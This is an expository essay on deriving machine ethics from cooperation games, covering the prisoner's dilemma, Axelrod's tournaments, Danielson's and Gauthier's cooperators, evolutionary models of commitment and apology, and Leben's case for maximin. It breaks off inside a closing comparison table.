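# Deriving machine ethics from cooperation games, and the risk of stopping at a rule that is only good enough

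## Cooperation games, moral machines and three meanings of "local optimum"

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and philosophy that aims to give computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. One of its older proposals starts from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers let computer programs play games that reward cooperation, keep the programs that do well, and treat the behaviour that survives as the beginnings of a machine's morality. The philosopher Peter Danielson devoted a book to the idea in 1992. His encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* compares the wider programme with artificial intelligence, whose researchers hoped to learn about thinking by building it, and suggests that the same approach might work for ethics.

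The main objection is that selection and learning tend to stop at the first rule that can compete with the others around it, which may be far worse than rules the process never reached. No single author sets out the whole dispute. Danielson, the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers and the machine ethicists Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit each supply parts of it, and the objection in this general form is a reconstruction. The objection depends heavily on the phrase "local optimum", which can mean three different things. Distinguishing them requires a game with specific numbers and some idea of how designers build moral machines.

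### The prisoner's dilemma

In a cooperation game, all players can do better by acting together than by each following self-interest alone. The prisoner's dilemma is the most studied example. In the version in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018), the police hold two partners in separate cells and offer each the same deal. A prisoner who testifies while the partner stays silent goes free, and the partner serves four years. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves three. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and testimony "defecting".

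The story matters less than the order of the outcomes, and simulations usually replace the jail terms with points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So you should defect in either case. The other player can reason the same way, and you both end up with 1.

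Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each. Moving there would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the game's only Nash equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, which means that a Pareto improvement is still possible.

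Pareto's test is weak, though. If one player defects and gets 5 while the other cooperates and gets nothing, no Pareto improvement is possible, because every other outcome would leave the defector with less. Exploitation therefore passes the test, even though mutual defection fails it.

Any four payoffs in the same order produce the same dilemma. The numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 also meet the condition that two cooperators earn more in total (6) than a defector and a cooperator do (5). Without this condition, players who met repeatedly could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

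Before anyone told the story of the prisoners, economists may already have known that choices which are best for each player separately can leave everyone worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Howard Raiffa, an early decision theorist, believed they "probably knew" this "for a long time before 1950."

### Repetition, and tit for tat

People often deal with each other more than once, so a player can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does after every possible history of play.

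Repeating the game is not enough to sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. Cooperating in the round before then brings no later benefit, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists call this argument backward induction. Real people do not follow it very well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as the argument predicts.

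The usual way round the problem is to leave the end open. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability *w*. The expected length of a game is then 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, so *w* = 0.9 gives ten rounds on average. A point in the second round counts for *w* points now, since the second round may never come, a point in the third round for *w*², and so on. Two players who cooperate throughout therefore each expect

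3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

Tit for tat is the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous through the computer tournaments of the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma for Species* (Hingston, 2009) lists it among the well-known strategies, along with Grim, which also starts by cooperating but defects forever once the other player defects.

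To find out whether any strategy does better against tit for tat than cooperating, we only need to check two alternatives, always defecting and alternating between defecting and cooperating. A player who faces tit for tat only ever meets two situations, one where the partner is about to cooperate and one where the partner is about to defect. Because the chance of another round never changes, the best move in each situation is the same every time it comes up. If the best reply to a partner about to cooperate is to cooperate, play stays cooperative for good. If the best reply is to defect, the partner will defect next, and the player can either keep defecting or cooperate once to get the partner to cooperate again, then defect again.

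A player who always defects takes 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after it. This fails to beat cooperation when

5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) ≤ 3/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 5 − 4*w* ≤ 3, so *w* must be at least 1/2.

A player who alternates, starting with a defection, takes 5, then 0, then 5, then 0. The expected total is 5 + 5*w*² + 5*w*⁴ + …, or 5/(1 − *w*²). This fails to beat cooperation when

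5/(1 − *w*²) ≤ 3/(1 − *w*).

Since 1 − *w*² equals (1 − *w*)(1 + *w*), the condition reduces to 5 ≤ 3(1 + *w*), so *w* must be at least 2/3. Alternating sets the threshold because it is harder to deter. With these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium whenever *w* is at least 2/3, meaning that games last at least three rounds on average.

| Expected points against tit for tat | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.6 | *w* = 0.9 |
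|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 5.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Always defect | 5.7 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Alternate, starting with a defection | 6.0 | 7.8 | 26.3 |

The middle column shows why checking constant defection is not enough. At *w* = 0.6 it no longer pays, but alternating still does.

But tit for tat is not the only answer to the repeated game. If your partner always defects, your best response is to defect too, so a pair of constant defectors is in equilibrium at every value of *w*. Two players who both use Grim are in equilibrium once *w* reaches 1/2. Danielson notes that the repeated dilemma has infinitely many equilibria. He concludes that tit for tat's success proves only that it is rational to play it if enough others do. The harder task for ethics is to choose among many strategies, each of which could be a workable moral norm for a group that had already adopted it.

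### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to choose in ways that respect moral considerations, whether or not it understands them. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, describe the aim as designing artificial agents "to act as if they are moral agents". The phrase "as if" deliberately leaves open whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, want to defer that question because engineers have to make autonomous systems behave acceptably whatever the answer is.

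The 2005 article divides the ways of doing this into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, and later writers have largely kept the division. In top-down design, the designers choose a moral principle and program the machine to apply it. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) gives the golden rule, utilitarianism and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as examples. In bottom-up design, moral behaviour emerges from selection, learning or experience rather than from a theory that designers write in. Designers build an environment in which the machine tries out actions and earns rewards for good ones, or in which programs mutate and the fitter ones reproduce. In hybrid design, learning or selection works within goals or limits that the designers set.

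Allen and colleagues ask whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if this delays its work for its owner. A top-down designer with utilitarian views would have the robot estimate the benefits and harms to everyone and pick the action with the best total. A bottom-up designer might simulate thousands of robots on a street where helping others sometimes leads to receiving help, and keep the robots that thrive. A hybrid designer might do the same but rule out in advance any robot that walks past someone in mortal danger.

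Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) find a similar split in research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right values. "Values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that one can reasonably defend, and we learn about the two in different ways.

Deriving machine ethics from cooperation games is a mostly bottom-up approach, but a designer still chooses the payoffs, sets *w*, decides which programs meet which, and writes the rule by which winners multiply. A designer who lowers *w* from 0.9 to 0.4 stops tit for tat from being an equilibrium, without stating any ethical view. Danielson reports a general criticism that simulations embed assumptions in a form that makes them hard to identify and criticise, and it applies here with some force.

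The goal of a bottom-up design is also hard to define. In a top-down design the theory defines what counts as moral, whereas in a bottom-up design, Wallach writes, the goal, "if there is one, functions more as an ideal to be discovered". He thinks it is unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have, or how to define it usefully for a system that organises itself. If the goal is undefined, it is hard to tell whether the process has reached it or merely stopped.

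### What "stuck at a local optimum" can mean

The term "local optimum" comes from the mathematics of search. In this original sense, it is a rule that no small change improves, although a very different rule would do better. Similarly, a walker in fog who always steps uphill, and stops when every step leads down, may end up on a small hill beside a mountain.

A constructed example shows how this can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. A program plays ten rounds against a partner who defects until the program has cooperated in both of the previous two rounds. The program's strategy is a fixed list of ten moves, and it learns by changing one move at a time and keeping the change if its total score rises. It starts with ten defections and scores 10. Switching any single move to cooperation earns 0 instead of 1 in that round, and the partner keeps defecting, so the total falls to 9 and the program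 rejects the change. If it had cooperated in all ten rounds, it would have scored 0 in each of the first two and 3 in each of the other eight, for a total of 24.

Whether the program gets stuck depends on how many moves it can change at once. If it could change two neighbouring moves together, it could cooperate in rounds one and two, defect against a cooperating partner in round three for 5 points, and finish with 12. Ten defections would then no longer be a local optimum. So a claim that a rule is a local optimum is incomplete unless it specifies which changes count as small.

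Trying every possible strategy would avoid the trap, and this is feasible for very simple programs. Danielson mentions work that builds all possible players up to a given complexity and tests them by simulated evolution. But a strategy that looks back over the last three rounds needs a reply to each of 64 possible histories, which allows 2⁶⁴ strategies (about 18 billion billion), not counting the opening moves. For anything beyond very simple programs, a search has to go step by step and can therefore get stuck at a local optimum.

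Kuipers (2016) uses the phrase differently in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*. He writes that players who each maximise their own utility are subject to "bad local optima", from which an individual cannot deviate without doing even worse. He is describing an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another possible outcome. For example, in a population of constant defectors in the repeated game, each player expects 10 points per game at *w* = 0.9. A lone newcomer who plays tit for tat gives up a point by cooperating in the first round and expects 9. If everyone played tit for tat, everyone would expect 30.

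Constant defection is the best possible reply to constant defectors. A newcomer who examined every strategy would still choose it, so the problem is not a failed search. Each player defects because the others do, so the remedy has to change several players' strategies at once or change the game. In the example with the wary partner, by contrast, it was enough for one program to search better.

This distinction matters for Kuipers's account of what morality is for. He argues that societies gain resources through cooperation, that cooperation requires trust, and that trusting others means accepting that they could take advantage of you. In the dilemma, a player who cooperates risks getting 0 instead of 1. In his view, societies use moral rules and other social norms to encourage their members to be trustworthy, which offers a way out of bad equilibria. Robots that are to live among people must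 therefore follow those norms and earn trust as people do.

His favourite illustration is traffic. If people could drive anywhere on the road, everyone would have to go slowly and carefully. Once they all keep to the right, travel is faster and safer for everybody. This better equilibrium needs little enforcement, because each driver wants to keep right when everyone else does. The prisoner's dilemma is harder, because in a single round you gain by defecting even when your partner cooperates. Kuipers acknowledges in his 2018 article that mutual cooperation in the dilemma is not an equilibrium, since either player can disrupt it alone. A norm that only sets expectations is therefore not enough. It has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty of more than 2 points for every defection, or rely on future meetings, as tit for tat does. Kuipers mentions both formal and informal penalties,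 from prison to the displeasure of a prisoner's former associates.

Cooperation becomes harder as the group grows. Kuipers also discusses the public goods game, in which players pay into a common pool that is multiplied and shared out equally. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and the pool is doubled. If all pay in, each ends with 20. A free rider who keeps his coins while the other three pay in ends with 25. If nobody pays, each ends with 10, but a player who pays in when the others don't ends with 5.

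A search may also stop at an inferior rule because somebody decided that the rule was good enough. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for stopping a search at the first option that meets a set standard. He reasoned that people cannot examine all their options. In a shorter article of the same year, Wallach (2007) summarises Simon's view and adds that a computer might consider many more options than a person can, and so might find a better course of action that people would miss. For a program that plays games, the standard is an aspiration level, which is the payoff set as good enough.

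Satisficing need not end at a local optimum. Suppose a program with an aspiration level of 2 points per round plays ten rounds against tit for tat, and the first strategy it tries is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. It scores 25, or 2.5 per round, and stops searching, although cooperating in the third round as well would have raised the total to 26. One can object that the aspiration level was too low or that searching further would have taken little effort, but not that the method was unable to find an improvement.

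The three charges therefore need different evidence. To show that a search is trapped, one must name a better rule and show that the available steps do not lead to it. To show that a population is in an inferior equilibrium, one must show that everyone could do better by changing together but nobody can do better by changing alone. To criticize a satisficer, one must argue about whether its standard is high enough and what further search would have required. "Local optimum" properly describes the trapped search, while "inferior equilibrium" and "satisficing" are clearer names for the other two. An argument against bottom-up design can seem stronger than it is if it switches between these meanings.

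All three charges still measure a rule by the points it earns, and the rule with the most points may not be the morally best one. Against a partner who always cooperates, constant defection earns 5 points a round, the most any strategy can earn, but it does so by taking everything from someone who never retaliates. The prisoners' story has a similar problem. Kuipers gives its cooperative rule as "Don't rat on your partner!" Whether that rule is moral surely depends on what the prisoners did and to whom, but the table includes no payoff for the victim.

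Allen and colleagues observe that a good chess program wins chess games, and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors with little supervision. Moral behaviour has no such clear specification. In a shorter article, Wallach raises the same problem for evolutionary methods, asking how to describe the survival of the "most moral" in terms that a selection process could use. He also suspects that greed may be essential to evolution. If so, a designer who relies on selection alone could be breeding for a trait that morality is supposed to restrain.

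## The case for building morality from winning strategies

Greedy programs did badly in Axelrod's tournaments, where programs competed for points. If greed were essential to evolution, as Wallach suspects, they should have won. People who want to build machine morality from the bottom up start from this result. They claim that a process that counts only each player's own score can still produce players that cooperate.

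### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, complains that researchers had learned little about how to play the prisoner's dilemma well from hundreds of articles on it. So he invited game theorists from five disciplines to submit programs to play it, and received fourteen. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program called RANDOM that cooperated half the time. Each game lasted 200 moves and used the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the table above. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that never did would get 200 each. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get steadier scores.

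Tit for tat, sent in by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won the tournament with an average of 504 points a game. It can never outscore the partner it is playing, because it defects only after the partner has done so, but it won by scoring well with many different partners.

Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, leaving aside a few tricks in the last moves. The top eight entries were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points. None of the others was nice, and the best of them averaged 401. Nice programs raised each other's averages because they earned about 600 points in games with each other.

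Being nice was not enough to come first, though. The lowest-scoring nice program was the unforgiving Grim, entered under the name FRIEDMAN. Axelrod concluded that forgiveness also helps a program score well. He illustrates this best with a game between tit for tat and JOSS, a program that copies tit for tat but makes an unprovoked defection 10 per cent of the time. JOSS defected on move 6, tit for tat retaliated on move 7, JOSS retaliated on move 8, and the two kept alternating defections. JOSS made a second unprovoked defection on move 25, which started another series of retaliations, and from then on both defected on every move. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had always cooperated.

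For the second tournament, Axelrod sent every entrant his analysis of the first, published as *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). He received sixty-two programs from six countries. Each move now had a small fixed chance of being the last, so nobody could plan a defection for the end. Only Rapoport submitted tit for tat, as he had in the first tournament, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

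Some entrants had concluded from the first report that they should be more forgiving, and others that forgiving programs could be exploited. A program called TESTER defected on the first move to test its partner's response. If the partner retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. If not, it soon settled into defecting on every other move. This worked very well against "tit for two tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row. But TESTER came only forty-sixth, because too many partners punished it. Axelrod added a third property to his list, prompt retaliation after an uncalled-for defection. The fourth was clarity. Partners could easily work out tit for tat's strategy, and then did best by cooperating with it.

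He then simulated what would happen if successful programs multiplied, with each program's share of the next generation depending on its score in the current one. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak programs. After the weak programs died out, HARRINGTON died out too. Tit for tat led throughout and was still growing after a thousand generations.

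This simulation began with many cooperative programs, but a lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors earns 9 points when *w* = 0.9, while the defectors earn 10. Axelrod's answer is that tit-for-tat players may arrive in a group. If a share *p* of a newcomer's games are with other newcomers, and it earns 30 points in each of those games, its average score is 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*). This exceeds 10 when *p* is greater than 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

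Unlike tit-for-tat players, defectors gain nothing by arriving in a group. In a population of tit-for-tat players, each native expects 30 points from a game with another native. A defector expects 14 from a game with a native and only 10 from a game with another defector. For supporters of the bottom-up approach, this asymmetry may matter more than the tournament victories, because it suggests that cooperation is easier to start than to destroy. The asymmetry also does not depend on tit for tat remaining the top strategy. Researchers have since trained programs that they rank above all earlier strategies, as *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports.

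### Programs that can read each other

According to Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Danielson admitted that he spent most of a weekend on a strategy he was sure would beat tit for tat, and failed. But he did not think tit for tat was moral, because it cooperates only to avoid losing points later, which he saw as far-sighted selfishness. In his view, a real test of morality is a dilemma that the players face once, with no later rounds to consider.

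In standard game theory, rational players defect in that case. The philosopher David Gauthier looked for a way out in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most at the moment. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate, even though it could get more by cheating them. If others can tell which kind you are, you may do better as a constrained maximiser, because people will make deals with you that they would refuse to make with a straightforward maximiser.

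How well others must be able to tell is a matter of arithmetic. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In the points used here, everybody gets 1 when no cooperation takes place. Successful cooperation adds 2, being fooled costs 1, and fooling somebody adds 4. The two dispositions therefore expect

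constrained: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: 1 + 4*rq*.

The constrained maximiser does better when *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*), where *p* is the chance of mutual recognition, *q* is the chance of successful deception, and *r* is the share of the population that is constrained. If half the population is constrained, *p* has to be more than 2.5 times *q*. If only a tenth is, *p* has to be more than 6.5 times *q*. So Gauthier's argument works best where honest people are already common and cheats are easy to spot.

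Danielson's book *Artificial Morality* (1992) moves this argument into software, where players can be completely transparent. He wrote programs in Prolog, a logic-based language, that can inspect each other's strategies before they move. If each program ran the other to predict its move, neither run would ever finish, because each would first have to run the other. One remedy is to cooperate only with programs whose text is identical to your own, but that excludes programs that follow the same policy but are written differently.

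Philipps's account covers four types of player. Unconditional cooperators always cooperate, and straightforward maximisers always defect. Conditional cooperators, which Gauthier had proposed, cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them. Danielson's own addition was the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. It therefore exploits the unconditional cooperator, who would have cooperated anyway. With the usual payoffs, each player in the left column earns these points in a single round:

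| | Unconditional cooperator | Straightforward maximiser | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Straightforward maximiser** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The conditional cooperator scores 2 points more than the straightforward maximiser against a conditional or reciprocal cooperator, and 2 points fewer against an unconditional one. It therefore does better on average as long as the other two cooperative types outnumber unconditional cooperators. When it meets another conditional cooperator, it gives up the 5 points it could get by defecting and accepts 3. But a program written to defect in that situation would be a different program, and its partner would detect the difference and defect too, leaving both with 1. Danielson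 can therefore say that his moral players solve a problem that amoral players cannot.

The table also shows why Gauthier objected to Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which he called a "moral monster". It never earns less than the conditional cooperator, and it earns more whenever there is somebody to exploit. Danielson replied that kindness to unconditional cooperators indirectly helps the straightforward maximisers who exploit them. Suppose half the population cooperates unconditionally, a quarter are straightforward maximisers and a quarter are conditional cooperators. The maximisers average 3 points, the conditional cooperators 2.5 and the unconditional cooperators 2.25. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they average 3.5, the maximisers still average 3, and the unconditional cooperators drop to 1.5. The unconditional cooperators then decline faster, which leaves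 the maximisers fewer of them to exploit. Gauthier compared this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

Philipps thinks the comparison is fatal once real people replace the rabbits. Even without that change, the exchange is awkward for the bottom-up approach, because Gauthier judged the winning program by a moral standard that did not come from the tournament.

### Intentions, agreements and apologies

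Danielson gave his programs one special ability, to read each other. Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and their colleagues have tried several other abilities. *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, by Han and Pereira, surveys this work, which uses evolutionary game theory, the study of populations in which strategies spread when they earn more than their rivals. The researchers add players with a new ability, such as making agreements or feeling guilt, and see whether those players spread and whether cooperation rises. They model emotions such as guilt and forgiveness as strategies, or rules of behaviour, and do not claim that the programs feel anything.

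In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players able to infer the other player's intentions from past play prevailed over those using tit for tat or "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They prevailed even when players sometimes made the wrong move by mistake and when recognising intentions meant a deduction from their payoff.

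A 2013 study looked at agreements made before a game, in which one player pays a fee to propose that both cooperate. Anyone who accepts and then defects has to compensate the proposer. Proposers came to dominate the population when the fee was small compared with the benefit of cooperating and the compensation was high enough. Raising the compensation above roughly the sum of the fee and the benefit of cooperating made no further difference. Han and Pereira conclude that contract law does not need extreme penalties for small matters.

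In the prisoner's dilemma, the mechanism deters players from breaking deals but lets some avoid the fee for proposing them. Suppose the fee is 0.5 points and the compensation for breaking a deal is 3. When two proposers meet, each gets 3 points for cooperating but one pays the fee, so they average 2.75. A player who accepts a deal and then defects gets 5 points but pays 3 in compensation, leaving 2, which is less than they would get by honouring the deal. However, a player who never proposes a deal and defects without one, but honours any deal that somebody else arranges, gets the full 3 points among proposers and never pays the fee. These free riders spread until they meet each other too often, since two of them have no deal and get only 1 point each. The population settles at six proposers for every free rider.

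Han and Pereira report that cooperation rises when proposers insist on splitting the fee. In the example, everyone who makes a deal then gets 2.75, so no one gains by letting others propose. Han and Pereira also found that a central institution that arranges the deals and charges everyone who commits does better than individuals arranging deals themselves, because it removes this kind of free riding.

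In another study from 2013, the players met repeatedly and sometimes defected by mistake. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The researchers therefore let players apologise by giving the other player some points, after which cooperation resumed. A population of only apologisers could cooperate perfectly, but players who accepted points for other people's mistakes and gave none for their own could exploit it. Apology alone did not produce much cooperation. It worked far better when the players had agreed beforehand to cooperate, and in either case it worked only when they gave enough points for the apology to be "sincere".

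Groups raise a problem that pairs do not have, because calling off a project when one member refuses to commit punishes everyone who was willing to contribute along with the refuser. Han and colleagues studied this problem in the public goods game, where a proposer can ask everyone to commit to paying in. They compared calling off the project with going ahead while limiting what refusers get out of it. Restriction led to more contributions, especially in large groups and when the public good was very valuable, even if enforcing it was quite expensive.

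These simulations are decent evidence that such abilities help cooperation once players have them, but weaker evidence about where the abilities would come from. The researchers wrote the strategies and set the fee, so the only moral habits that could spread through the populations were ones people had already thought of.

### From a tournament to a machine

One can reconstruct a common five-step pattern from the work of Axelrod, Danielson, Han and Pereira, although nobody in this literature lays out one standard procedure.

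1. **Choose the games.** This decides a good deal of what follows. Philipps points to Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that mutual defection is the worst result for both. In the table of payoffs, this means giving 0 for mutual defection and 1 to a lone cooperator. Now you should cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. Philipps calls the player who does this the Bully, and in Chicken it succeeds.

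2. **Choose the strategies that may compete.** Axelrod accepted whatever his entrants wrote, while Han and Pereira's models use a set of strategies written in advance. A strategy that nobody includes cannot win. Tit for two tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament, and he had even sent it to the contestants as a sample program, but nobody entered it.

3. **Select or train.** Designers can let high scorers multiply, as Axelrod did in his simulated generations. That only reshuffles the original entries. To get anything new, they have to add random mutations or let the programs learn from experience.

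4. **Extract the rule.** A winning program is not yet a moral principle. Axelrod studied individual games to explain why tit for tat won, and his advice to be nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear is his interpretation of the results.

5. **Install it.** Han and Pereira suggest that teams of robots with different skills could arrange commitments before a job. The team could shut out robots that refuse, or call off the mission if too few commit.

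According to Routledge's summary of Danielson's book, his moral robots beat amoral competitors in a tournament of games that included both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Routledge also says he wanted players to communicate and to test and copy each other's principles. The machines would then carry out the third and fourth steps themselves.

### Why anyone would trust the result

The method is attractive mainly because it seems to need no agreed moral theory. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether utilitarians or their opponents are right, and engineers cannot wait for them to agree. Danielson writes in his encyclopedia entry that it is sometimes easier to find out which of many simple agents copes best with a problem than to work out what a perfect agent would do, and he thinks this is especially helpful in a field so divided. The argument works only if people who disagree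 about morality can still agree on the games and the payoffs. They may well agree that two traders should keep their bargain, but they seem less likely to agree on how many points a household robot should get for leaving its work to help a stranger.

A second attraction is that the resulting rules can protect the machines that follow them from exploitation. A machine that is always kind invites abuse, as the unconditional cooperator's score of 0 against a maximiser shows. Danielson reports that simulations in this field tend to favour reciprocity and fairness over altruism, and that altruism alone does not solve common social dilemmas. Axelrod also proves that tit for tat is in equilibrium if *w* is at least 2/3, and this holds even against exploiters that nobody has invented yet. But the players have to recognise each other and remember their last meeting, and a robot that sells umbrellas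 to tourists may never see the same customer twice. Danielson's programs don't need a second meeting, but they do need partners whose code is open to inspection and cannot be faked.

Supporters can also say that their proposals can be tested in a way that moral principles usually can't. Axelrod worried that tit for tat had just been lucky in its opponents, so he built six variants of the second tournament, each with a very different mix of programs. Tit for tat won five and came second in the other. Danielson hopes that such experiments could test some of the differences between rival schools of ethics, and he mentions simulations in which agents bargain in ways typical of different schools.

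This approach assumes that the test resembles the world in which the machine will work. Axelrod's results show that this assumption can easily fail. Tit for two tats would have won the first tournament, but it finished twenty-fourth in the second, when the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered it. The program was the same, but the other entrants submitted different strategies, partly because they had read that forgiveness works well.

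The last argument is that human morality probably arose in much the same way. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) applies the model to organisms from bacteria to primates, which need no foresight for it to work. Axelrod also describes soldiers in First World War trenches who, against their generals' orders, avoided harming the enemy as long as the enemy did the same. According to a British officer, French troops in one quiet sector fired "two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first". *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) describes the central place of reciprocity in human cooperation as a key conclusion of decades of research. Reciprocity here includes helping those who have helped you and those with a reputation for helping others.

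The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry goes further. His hypothesis, morality-as-cooperation, holds that morality is a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human social life. Different problems call for different solutions, so the theory predicts several kinds of moral rule. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements of seven behaviours that the theory predicts people will consider good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable.

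The evidence from Curry and his colleagues that people everywhere approve of cooperating is impressive, and it suggests that a designer should use several games, not only the prisoner's dilemma. However, they searched for seven cooperative behaviours, so they could not have discovered how much of morality has nothing to do with cooperation. The records also don't show how the approval arose. Applying the findings to machines requires a further assumption that a process which gave humans an acceptable morality would do the same for programs. Humans evolved over many generations in small groups whose members depended on each other and could be hurt, whereas a program in a tournament can lose only its score.

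## The case for working out the best rule directly

The philosopher Derek Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, agrees that human morality evolved because it helped self-interested creatures cooperate, but he thinks engineers should tackle the cooperation problem itself and not simulate the psychology that evolved to solve it. Someone who knows what a bridge is for can likewise design one without repeating the history of bridge building. Leben arrives at the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst-off person is best off.

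### From intuitions to a test for theories

Leben starts with the quick moral judgements that people make without being able to state the rule behind them. He thinks these judgements and most moral theories work well in ordinary life. In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he compares the theories to classical mechanics, which is accurate only for medium-sized objects at modest speeds.

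The extreme cases in morality are dilemmas in which every available action harms somebody. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Leben cites an experiment by April Bleske-Rechek and colleagues that varied who was on the side track. In it, 77.4 per cent of participants would divert the trolley towards a stranger, 51.8 per cent towards a cousin and 34.3 per cent towards a parent or sibling. A machine that learned from these judgements would pick up the principle that lives matter in proportion to shared genes, which few people would defend.

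Leben says we have to know what moral judgement is for before we can decide which human habits a machine should keep, just as we have to know what a cash register does before we can compare two of them. He thinks the function of moral judgement is to produce cooperation. His evidence is that tit for tat resembles two common moral rules, one against harming people who have not harmed you and one that permits retaliation against people who have. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, and tells unconvinced readers to think of the book as "cooperation for robots" instead.

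Leben defines a cooperation problem as one where self-interest leads to an equilibrium even though another outcome would be better for every player. He calls that outcome a universal Pareto improvement. Unlike an ordinary Pareto improvement, it must help every player. A moral theory passes his test if it always leads the players from the equilibrium to a universal Pareto improvement when there is one.

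The utilitarian rule of choosing the highest total payoff selects mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but Leben constructs a "repugnant" version in which it does not. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. The first player can get 3 by exploiting the second, while the second can get 1,000 by exploiting the first. The highest total is 1,000, so a utilitarian would tell the first player to accept exploitation.

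Less extreme numbers show the same thing:

| Outcome | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Sum | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Only Row defects | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Only Column defects | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The players' total payoff is highest, at 10, when Row defects and Column cooperates. Maximin selects the outcome with the highest minimum payoff, which is mutual cooperation. This is also the only outcome that both players prefer to the equilibrium.

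The utilitarian answer looks less foolish if the players can share their winnings. Row could defect, collect 10 and give Column 5, which leaves both better off than if they had cooperated. Maximin would then favour the same move. The two rules conflict here only because Column cannot get compensation.

The other rival theory Leben considers is libertarianism, which forbids violating people's rights but imposes no duty to help them. He thinks it rules out exploitation in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma but fails in a game called Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together and get 2 each, or either can catch a hare alone and get 1. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt hares, although both would prefer to share the stag. A hunter who settles for a hare takes nothing from the other, so libertarianism gives no reason to join the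 stag hunt.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Repugnant version | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | Cooperate | Accept exploitation | Cooperate |
| Libertarian rights | Cooperate | Cooperate | No reason to cooperate |
| Maximin | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

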